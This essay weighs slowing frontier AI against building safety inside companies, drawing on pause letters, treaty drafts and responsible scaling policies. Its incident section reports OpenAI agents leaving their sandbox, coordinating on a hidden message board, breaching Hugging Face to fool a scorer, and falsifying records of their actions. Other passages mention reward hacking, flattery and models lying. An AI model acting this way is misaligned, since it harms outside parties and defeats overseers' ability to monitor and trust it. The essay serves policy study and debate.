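# Slowing AI Development for Safety or Pursuing Safety Through Commercial Companies: The Costs of Each and the Objections

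## The two strategies and how the dispute arose

Slowing AI development and building safer AI inside commercial companies are two strategies for reducing the danger from advanced artificial intelligence. Supporters of the first want developers or governments to limit how fast or how far AI capabilities advance. Supporters of the second want people who take the danger seriously to build AI themselves, or sell tools that make it safer, and to use their revenue, research and example to change the rest of the industry. Both groups worry that AI could become powerful enough to do enormous harm before anyone knows how to control it. In 2026 the two strategies became harder to distinguish, when leaders of the top AI companies began to ask for slower progress while continuing to build AI.

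### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term also covers the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A model works as an agent when its developer lets it carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one, for example by running programs.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is hard because developers do not write a model's goals down as rules. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that a model first learns to imitate human writing. Developers then train it by trial and error, making behavior that scores well more likely. What scores well can differ from what the developer wanted. Bengio gives the example of flattery, which a model learns because people rating answers often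 prefer the ones that agree with them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an older case of what researchers call reward hacking, in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over and never finished the race.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. One way this could happen is through recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable AI models, which then do the same. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* described how occasional misalignment in today's models could compound as those models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. Anthropic had not reached full recursive self-improvement, and its staff still chose which problems to work on. But by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the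 company merged. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic conceded that this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity.

The last term, externality, comes from economics and means a cost that falls on people who are not party to the decision or sale that causes it. The usual example is factory smoke, which dirties the homes of neighbors who have no part in the factory's sales. Similarly, an AI company that trains a dangerous model collects the revenue if all goes well, but most of the damage from a disaster would fall on people who were not its customers and never agreed to the risk. A slowdown enforced by law deals with this problem from outside the company, while the commercial strategy depends on companies choosing to bear costs that the market does not charge them.

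### Forms of slowing and forms of commercial safety work

The simplest slowdown is a pause of fixed length. Developers stop training models above a set limit, usually on computing power, and start again on a known date.

A conditional moratorium has no end date and lasts until somebody shows that its condition has been met. If nobody ever does, it amounts to a permanent ban. In October 2025 Bengio, fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and many public figures signed a call to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain, until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports it. In September 2026 legislators in the British Parliament and the US Congress introduced bills to prohibit superintelligence.

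Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without halting development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes it as making sure that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm that they do.

A fixed pause, a conditional moratorium and pacing differ in practice largely in what happens when people cannot agree on whether a system is safe. Development resumes anyway after a fixed pause, stays stopped under a conditional moratorium, and continues under pacing at whatever speed the rules allow.

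On the commercial side, a safety-focused company builds frontier models and states safety as its founding purpose. Anthropic is the main example. Its leaders hope for what they call a "race to the top", in which one company's safety practices lead rivals to adopt them. A safety vendor builds no frontier models. It sells testing, monitoring, security or interpretability, which is the study of what goes on inside a model. Critics accuse Anthropic of speeding up the competition it wants to improve, but that criticism is weak against a firm selling monitoring software. However, a vendor's revenue depends on what customers will pay for, and they may not pay much to prevent a catastrophe that would mostly harm other people.

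### From Anthropic's founding to the 2023 letter

A group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. As Amodei describes their reasoning, refusing to build AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, and building it too fast would be reckless. They looked for a middle way, in which they would build carefully, succeed commercially, and get AI companies to compete on safety.

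The best-known demand for a halt came two years later, in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, with outside auditors to check compliance. Systems that followed the rules were to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a high standard to reach in six months.

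The institute had collected 27,565 signatures by May 5, 2023, and the total later passed 30,000. The signatories included Bengio, Stuart Russell (co-author of the standard AI textbook), the historian Yuval Noah Harari, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Elon Musk. Emad Mostaque also signed while running an AI company.

People immediately asked what the pause would cover and whether rivals would catch up, and the Future of Life Institute responded in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It said the pause would apply only to the largest training runs, using the amount of computation as a rough measure of power, and would not affect other research or existing products. It also said other countries could not catch up in six months. It cited biology as a precedent, where scientists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA and then agreed at a 1975 conference at Asilomar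 on rules for resuming them. The institute admitted that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", which left unclear what a six-month pause would achieve by itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, thought the demand for a pause was too weak. He called for an indefinite halt, arguing that solving alignment might take decades. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru objected that the demand drew attention away from harms AI was already causing, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that it lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed.

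No pause followed. Companies invested heavily in training larger models, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Observers credited the letter with making governments treat the subject as urgent. Amodei still holds that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because nobody would have known what to do with the time. He argues that models were then too weak to act coherently in the world or to deceive anyone much, and he compares studying alignment on them to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He is not a neutral judge, since his company spent those years building larger models. But advocates of slowing still have to address the point his argument raises, that a month of delay can be worth more at one stage of the technology than at another.

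### The turn of 2026

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the change of mood to a series of the companies' own disclosures. On April 7 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. On June 4 it became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism.

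In its post, Anthropic asked for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and said it expected to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It argued that a pause by one company alone would change who leads and accomplish little else. Some headlines described a broader request. Fortune (2026) reported that the company, valued at almost $1 trillion and preparing to go public, was urging an industry-wide pause.

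### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them as agents on a set of difficult problems called ExploitGym, in computing environments closed off from the internet and with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Without being instructed to, the agents reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

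Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, then announced it on July 16. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, staff connected it to the breach on July 20, and the company publicly took responsibility on July 21.

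OpenAI then let in outside investigators. The fullest independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated through an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks to produce information useful to the group. Many joined even though they noted in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside the assignment.

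METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In July, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) had described an attempt to steal the answers to the test. According to METR, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the effort gained them nothing. The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this. OpenAI reported that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved.

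These findings have limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and covered only part of the period. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where noted in its report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

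People on both sides of the dispute cite the incident. Those who want to slow down treat it as evidence that a leading company could lose control of its agents and not notice for a week. It is also a small but literal example of an externality, since Hugging Face bore some of the harm from a test it had no say in. Defenders of the commercial strategy can answer that the evidence came from inside a frontier company, and that better monitoring and training might correct the failures. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot" and promised to improve both. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators in a personal capacity, uses the same phrase and adds that there might not be another. Bengio concludes that such behavior could become more severe as capabilities grow unless developers revisit the principles by which they train the most advanced models.

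Amodei grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. He worries that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet. This forecast depends on capabilities continuing to improve faster than safeguards, which is a large part of what the two sides disagree about.

### The companies ask for a slower pace

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement.

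*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a count based on LinkedIn staff totals. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. Senior people were heavily represented among the signatories. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had signed the 2023 letter, thought the employee letter's wording was far too soft and doubted that "security measures" or "oversight" could hold back a superintelligence that was improving itself.

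Altman told reporters that week that he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace development, and that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. In September Amodei published the first of his essays on pacing. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed shared limits for the whole industry (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, asked the companies to agree on limits to how intelligent AI may become, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

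### Where the strategies part

The two strategies therefore overlap. A company can build frontier models and lobby for a common speed limit, as Anthropic now does, and a safety vendor can sell its products with or without a pause. The 2023 signatories asked developers to turn their effort toward making existing systems safer and more reliable, not to stop all AI work. Someone with one career, one donation or one vote still has to decide which strategy deserves more weight, and that depends on six questions.

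1. How much time would a slowdown really gain, and could researchers use that time to make AI safer?
2. What would people lose if medical, scientific and economic benefits arrived later, or never?
3. Would a slowdown hold, or would less cautious companies and countries use it to take the lead?
4. Does a safety-focused company that builds frontier models push its competitors to go faster?
5. Will such a company keep its safety commitments when keeping them costs it revenue, investment or its place in the race?
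6. Will customers pay for the kind of safety that prevents a catastrophe, or only for the kind that makes a product work better for them?

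## The case for slowing frontier AI

The argument for slowing down has four premises. AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Learning how to make it safe takes time. Developers would not suffer all the harm from a catastrophe, so they will tend to move faster than is good for everyone else. People might never recover from such a catastrophe. If all four hold, then holding back capabilities while safety research continues should lower the total risk. Most critics accept part of this argument, but they differ widely over which part they reject.

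### The premises and who denies them

A model with a bad goal can do much more harm if it can plan for weeks and find security flaws by itself. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sort the resulting dangers by whether humanity would survive them. They think it probably would survive the wars, engineered diseases and mass unemployment that very capable tools might bring. Their main fear is a system that could take power from people permanently. Critics of this premise point out that defenses improve along with capabilities. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects well-built AI to be among the best protections against AI that somebody builds carelessly or misuses.

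Most of the evidence that safety takes time is that developers have not solved easier problems. Scher and colleagues noted in 2025 that users could still get models to produce what developers tried to block, and that models still cheated on tests and lied to users. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face the following July were also trying to cheat on a test. People who expect AI to automate alignment research will worry less about time, since many copies of a model working in parallel might do years of work in weeks. Scher and colleagues answer that early automated researchers may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may already be too dangerous to rely on.

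The externality remains even when executives mean well. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* suggests that the heads of the leading companies may understand the danger and carry on because each thinks he is the lesser evil. If so, replacing reckless executives with careful ones would not end the race. Amodei disputes part of this premise because he believes competition for employees and customers can reward safety as well as speed.

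Societies usually make a technology safe by learning from accidents. After an air crash, investigators find the cause and regulators change the rules. That method fails if the first serious accident leaves nobody able to change anything. Scher and colleagues write that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Some critics expect society to adapt to AI by building defenses, as it has with other dangerous technologies. MIRI researchers reply that attackers may have the advantage until defenders catch up, and that defending against some weapons, perhaps biological ones, may never be practical.

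Someone can accept all four premises and still oppose a slowdown. Safety knowledge has to arrive before dangerous capability does, so a slowdown helps only if it delays capability more than it delays safety. A badly drawn rule could stop experiments that alignment researchers need, and a rule that binds only careful developers could give careless ones the lead. Some of the most serious opponents of a slowdown share the fear of catastrophe but expect one of these failures.

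### Why safety researchers dismissed the idea

For years, most people who worried about an AI catastrophe did not try to slow AI down. In *Against SURA*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) recalls that until about 2023 they thought a global pause was unlikely and instead prepared for a race in which careful companies would build up a lead, then use it for alignment research at the last moment.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts published the first full challenge to that attitude, *Let's think about slowing down AI*, in December 2022, three months before the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Grace (2022) accused her colleagues of a double standard. They had spent about fifteen years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, but they thought it delusional to ask people to stop building dangerous ones. She had no firm view on any particular measure, but she thought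 people's first guess should be that some AI research should probably be slowed, and that they should think hard before rejecting the idea.

She had collected a long list of reasons people gave for rejecting a slowdown. It would mostly affect the United States and the friendliest companies, so someone less careful would develop advanced AI first. Convincing the world of the danger was hopeless, and so was coordinating a worldwide response. Campaigning would turn AI researchers against safety researchers who needed their goodwill. Any delay would be either too short to matter or permanent. Regulators would not understand what they were regulating. Some people also had a personal reason, which was that they hoped AI would greatly lengthen human life and did not want to die before it could.

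Grace argues that valuable technologies can be stopped, and lists some that societies have held back out of caution or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have avoided genetically modifying human beings without any explicit agreement, and Chinese authorities imprisoned someone who edited the genes of babies. Neglect can also hold back a valuable technology. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of a mold on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing roughly 300,000 Americans a year.

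These cases refute the claim that profit always wins. They are weaker evidence that governments would give up a technology that could bring military and economic dominance to whoever gets it first. Nuclear weapons are the closest comparison, and several states built them before others agreed to limit their spread. The strep A vaccine is also an awkward example for advocates of slowing AI, because it suggests that caution can lead to a great many deaths.

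Grace also questions whether AI development is an arms race. She starts with a game in which each of two players can spend one unit to build a weapon, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. Building is always the better move in that game. Grace then adds a 50% chance that everything is lost if anybody builds, which lowers each player's expected payoff by ten units. With that risk, a player does better to hold back if the other holds back, and to build if the other builds.

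Grace admits that she invented the numbers, but the game shows how much depends on the odds. With her payoffs, building is always the better move when the chance of destruction is below 45%, and never when it is above 90%. If destruction is ten times as bad as losing the race, the lower figure falls to about 8%, while the upper one stays at 90%. So two players who see even a modest risk of extinction have good reason to stop together, though each still has reason to race if it is sure the other will. This supports an agreement much better than it supports stopping alone. In a more elaborate model, however, Grace finds cases where a player should put everything into safety even while its rival races, because the rival can use some of the safety research.

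She points out that even a one-year delay gives the world eight billion person-years, and people need to use only a little of that time well. Public opinion and relations between countries can also change a lot in a year. She also thinks regulators can slow AI without understanding it, because badly designed rules usually slow things down anyway. That may be true, but it supports slowing all AI more than it supports stopping only the largest models while safety research and medical uses continue.

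In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) calls the stakes of regulating AI too much minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little. She also thinks a halt is unlikely to last extremely long, because people will not forget about the technology if it is as good as its supporters believe.

### How much to stop, and for how long

The October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed, calls for a prohibition but leaves most practical questions open. It doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists had reached the consensus needed to lift the prohibition, or how to enforce it.

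PauseAI, a campaign group that the software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control (PauseAI, 2024). It urges individual countries, above all the United States, to start right away. But it does not expect anyone to give up a competitive advantage for long unless others stop too, so it also wants a global pause, with an international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* explains that the pause would cover only the largest general-purpose models, and that development should resume once people can build provably safe AI.

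This proposal's capability limit and its condition for ending the pause are both hard to apply in 2026. Today's frontier models are far more capable than GPT-4, so a limit at that level would forbid companies to train models much weaker than the ones they already sell. No developer can prove that a large model is safe, so if PauseAI means strict proof, the pause might never end.

The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that aims to include every country. The treaty would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total, require approval and supervision between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave training below 10²² unrestricted. The upper limit is low by current standards, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations to train. People could continue to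 use existing models.

The treaty would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence. The authors think such restrictions are normally a bad idea but see little choice, because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would then be monitoring it. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress. The authors hope to keep the ban narrow, with exceptions for specific applications such as self-driving cars.

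To check compliance, governments would locate the world's AI chips and track new ones as factories produce them. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility open to inspectors. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would help detect forbidden research. The authors think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do that research.

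The halt could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include years of success in alignment research, a consensus about which methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

Scher and colleagues rejected less demanding plans. They favor a long halt over a five-year pause because nobody knows how hard alignment is and governments could always end a long halt early, though they grant that five years might reduce the risk substantially. Waiting for clearer signs of danger would require forecasts that nobody can reliably make. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to control how people use it, which is more intrusive than controlling training. Monitoring only new chips would leave the existing ones available for a secret project.

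MIRI acknowledges that under a halt the world would forgo useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and governments could abuse the monitoring. It responds to the worry about authoritarianism by arguing that the current course is worse, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. A commenter in a debate under *AI pause will likely backfire* makes a related point, that countries mostly contained nuclear weapons without creating a global dictatorship. The weakest part of MIRI's case is its repeated appeal to a 10% chance of extinction. That risk justifies a halt only to the extent that a halt would lower it, and MIRI concedes that a covert project could defeat the agreement.

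The AI Futures Project would rather slow AI development than stop it. The group became known for an earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, which Vice President JD Vance read, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In its new scenario, Plan A, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, according to the announcement of *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026). Developers publish all their AI research so that countries can see what the others are doing, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Each side can also destroy the other's new computing power if the deal breaks down. The group recommends this course but does not predict that governments will take it.

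Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, turns the group's views into a sequence of steps. The United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown, either Plan A or the MIRI treaty. Development should resume only if the talks fail and China's government seems determined to race no matter what. Even then, it should go as slowly as possible without letting China win, while the United States tries to slow China down.

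The fallback matters because critics often attack pauses that lack one. Alexander objects to the view that a company must stop by itself and raise awareness, with no plan for what to do if the race continues. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks Alexander is attacking the weakest version of a unilateral pause. Irving describes a company that stops its capabilities research on terms it sets for itself, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and starts training again if nobody follows.

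The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* announced a milder plan, in which countries would pause AI development only if AI safety institutes judged the risks unacceptable. The plan would not slow development before then. But it depends on the institutes recognizing the danger in time, and Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone can do so.

### Support among the public and researchers

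None of the ambitious proposals has the political support it needs, as Scher and colleagues admit about their own. The public is more sympathetic, and in October 2024 PauseAI cited figures of 64% and 69% for the share of Americans who support a pause. But people who support a pause in a poll have not agreed to a particular length or to giving anything up for it. Both figures also predate the events of 2026, including the Hugging Face attack, which gave campaigners a vivid example. US senator Bernie Sanders built his case on the attack in *Pause AI Development NOW* (2026).

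The evidence on AI researchers' views is more about how dangerous they think AI is than about whether they want to slow it down. In a 2023 survey of researchers at top AI conferences, cited by Scher and colleagues, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that the outcome would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" if AI came to outperform people at every task. Those respondents did not necessarily want to slow down. Amodei, who runs a company that builds frontier models, has himself put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10% to 25%.

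### What would anyone do with the time?

Amodei objected to the 2023 letter on the grounds that nobody would have known how to use the extra time. That objection is a good test for any proposed pause, but his own answer to it has changed because models in 2026 act as agents and sometimes cheat and deceive, so alignment researchers can study the behavior they want to prevent. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He now believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent that time on alignment.

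In 2022 Grace allowed that safety research might be more effective with more advanced AI, in which case people who can delay AI only for a limited time should save that delay for later. She thought the question could go either way. Alexander relies on the same reasoning in his backup plan, in which careful companies stop just short of superintelligence and use their lead to work on alignment. The plan is difficult because a company has to recognize the last safe moment to stop when it comes.

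The objection that researchers lacked good models to experiment on is also much stronger for laboratory work than for political work. Governments need years to negotiate treaties and set up chip inspections, and they could have begun in 2023 without a more capable model to study. Scher and colleagues argue that delay makes both harder, because chips spread and states may start building secret facilities.

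People now disagree more about how much time is enough than about whether time is useful. Lifland and his colleagues do not believe that anyone is a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even if AI helps with the research. They think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The mathematician Olle Häggström rejects pacing altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where he thinks the only sane thing to do is stop. He had earlier likened Amodei's plan to slowing to 50, but after reading the second essay he decided that 85 would have been more accurate. The comparison omits a slower car's shorter braking distance, although at 85 the difference is small. Pacing could work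 if testers can detect dangerous capabilities far enough ahead, but Häggström doubts that they can.

In November 2026 Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well. A week later, Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that Amodei would support a pause if it were verifiable, global and included China. Lifland and his colleagues also want an agreement with China, but they want the United States to stop first and negotiate afterwards.

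## The case for pursuing safety through commercial companies

Amodei founded Anthropic with colleagues on the theory that one careful developer could change the others. Amodei argues that the danger from AI depends on how carefully developers train their models, how well they can see what a model is doing, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A company that does these things well has safer models, and if rivals copy it, their models become safer too. The company may then lower the total risk even though it builds the technology it worries about.

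Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean showing by example that responsible practices are possible, then using market pressure to spread them. He rejects the reading that the name suggests, which is a plan to build safe AI before anyone builds the unsafe kind. The theory combines several mechanisms, and some could work while others fail.

### Money and access to frontier models

Commercial revenue can pay for computing and staff on a scale that grants rarely reach. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic guessed that the computation used to train the largest models would grow about a thousandfold in five years. An organization living on grants of a fixed size would fall further behind every year, while a company that sells its models can pay for the next one out of sales and investment. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which buys a lot of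 evaluation but would not keep a developer at the frontier. Anthropic, meanwhile, had made a profit for two quarters in a row, according to Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

This reduces risk only if the money funds safety research that the company would not have done anyway to sell its product. Amodei says that Anthropic has always devoted a substantial fraction of its efforts to studying the risks, addressing them and informing the public. "Substantial" could describe a wide range of amounts, and investors who paid for growth may prefer that additional money go to capabilities.

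Anthropic's other original reason was scientific. It argued in a 2023 essay that large models differ from small ones in sudden and unpredictable ways, and that the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods also work only with capable models. One is debate, in which models argue opposing sides so that a person can judge between them. Anthropic thought buying access to somebody else's model was not enough, because researchers who study a model's internals or change its training need to develop it themselves.

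This argument holds only if the important problems appear first in frontier models, and early enough to be fixed. Some safety research does not need frontier models. Anthropic's own essay described interpretability work on small language models and a plan to train traits such as deception into small models, because they are too weak to do harm.

The Hugging Face attack strengthened the case for close access. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the evaluation group Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo's remedy, though, is to place outside evaluators inside the companies. They would not have to build a frontier model themselves, but they would need a company that builds one to let them in.

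### How a practice could spread

Anthropic's policy in 2023 was to publish safety research and generally withhold research that makes models more capable. A rival can adopt a published method without paying to invent it, but it still needs a reason to do so. Matuschak, in *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, found Anthropic's 2023 essay unpersuasive, partly because it did not explain why other laboratories would take notice of Anthropic's safety work, or how the company's founders, funders and employees would resist their incentives to go faster.

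The essay did give part of an answer, which was that developers will invest in safety methods that also make their models more valuable. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made chatbots more useful, and the whole industry adopted it. Developers need some other reason to adopt a method that costs money and adds nothing a customer would notice.

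Amodei's main example is hiring. He says that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. When one of them accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was why they chose Anthropic. After a few candidates have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers or the media sometimes have a similar effect.

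This is plausible, since frontier companies compete hard for researchers and would notice if they lost several for the same reason. But it works only for practices that candidates can see from outside and care about enough to turn down another offer. A rival might also find it easier to look responsible than to be responsible. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may cite a practice because they want to fit Anthropic's culture, which would mislead the rival about how much the practice matters, though he thinks the effects are usually good. The evidence is also weak, because Amodei is describing his own experience and calls the practice only "X", so outsiders cannot check his account against a particular case.

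Governments may listen to a leading company because it knows things they cannot easily find out. Four days after Amodei published his September essay, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would invite the largest AI laboratories to discuss how to support efforts to "pace the frontier", a phrase from his title. But AFP's *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) also reports that US President Donald Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" two days earlier.

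Political influence reduces risk only if the company asks for rules that make AI safer, including ones that hurt its own business. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but he questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning. In Amodei's favor, he publicly fought a 2025 attempt to stop US states from regulating AI when there was no federal AI law.

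The remaining mechanism would work even if no other company copied the careful one. If several companies are going to build powerful AI whatever happens, it is safer for one of the leaders to be careful. This argument assumes that the others can't be stopped. It also assumes that the careful company takes business, staff or influence from careless ones rather than just adding another competitor. Critics say that Anthropic has made all the companies develop AI faster.

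Anthropic tried at first to avoid speeding up the field. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and released it only when the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed. Amodei now acknowledges what he calls a real tension in being ahead, because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but also speeds up the field.

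### The spread of responsible scaling policies

Responsible scaling policies are the best-documented test of whether companies copy one another. In such a policy, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it must have before it develops or releases a model with those capabilities. Anthropic's first version dates to September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to evaluate their models for severe risks and put safeguards in place. Three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already released detailed policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

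By December 2025 METR counted twelve developers with a published policy. The nine additions were Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

The best evidence of imitation is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of Anthropic's closest rivals, adopted the same basic design within about eight months, though no law required them to. Anthropic cannot take all the credit, because METR introduced the concept in 2023 and might have persuaded another company to try it first if Anthropic had not.

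An obvious rival explanation for the nine later policies is that governments asked for them. The Seoul commitments came first. Then California's SB 53 required large developers to publish a framework, and the European Union's code of practice asked its signatories to define measurable levels of risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Legislators may have found such rules easier to write because companies had already shown that they could follow something similar. That would give Anthropic indirect credit, but it is hard to prove.

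Also, not every company imitated the others. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

The twelve policies vary a good deal in what they promise. All describe safeguards for releasing a model and some form of accountability, and nine set capability thresholds. Only eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI set conditions for halting a release but not development, and Cohere sets neither. Cohere's policy concentrates on harms such as malware and discriminatory output rather than the catastrophes that Anthropic's policy was meant to prevent.

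The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found a persistent gap between what companies published and what they did. By July 2026 the companies' frameworks were fuller but still had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The institute campaigned for the 2023 pause, so it is unlikely to judge companies leniently, but anyone can check these specific omissions. The number of published policies is therefore a poor guide to how many companies would actually stop, and Anthropic has revised its policy repeatedly since 2023.

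### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving an outside team ongoing, "employee-like" access. The team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. Anthropic's risk reports ran to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that the company still chose what to leave out (Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Altman promised the same kind of access at OpenAI that day (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

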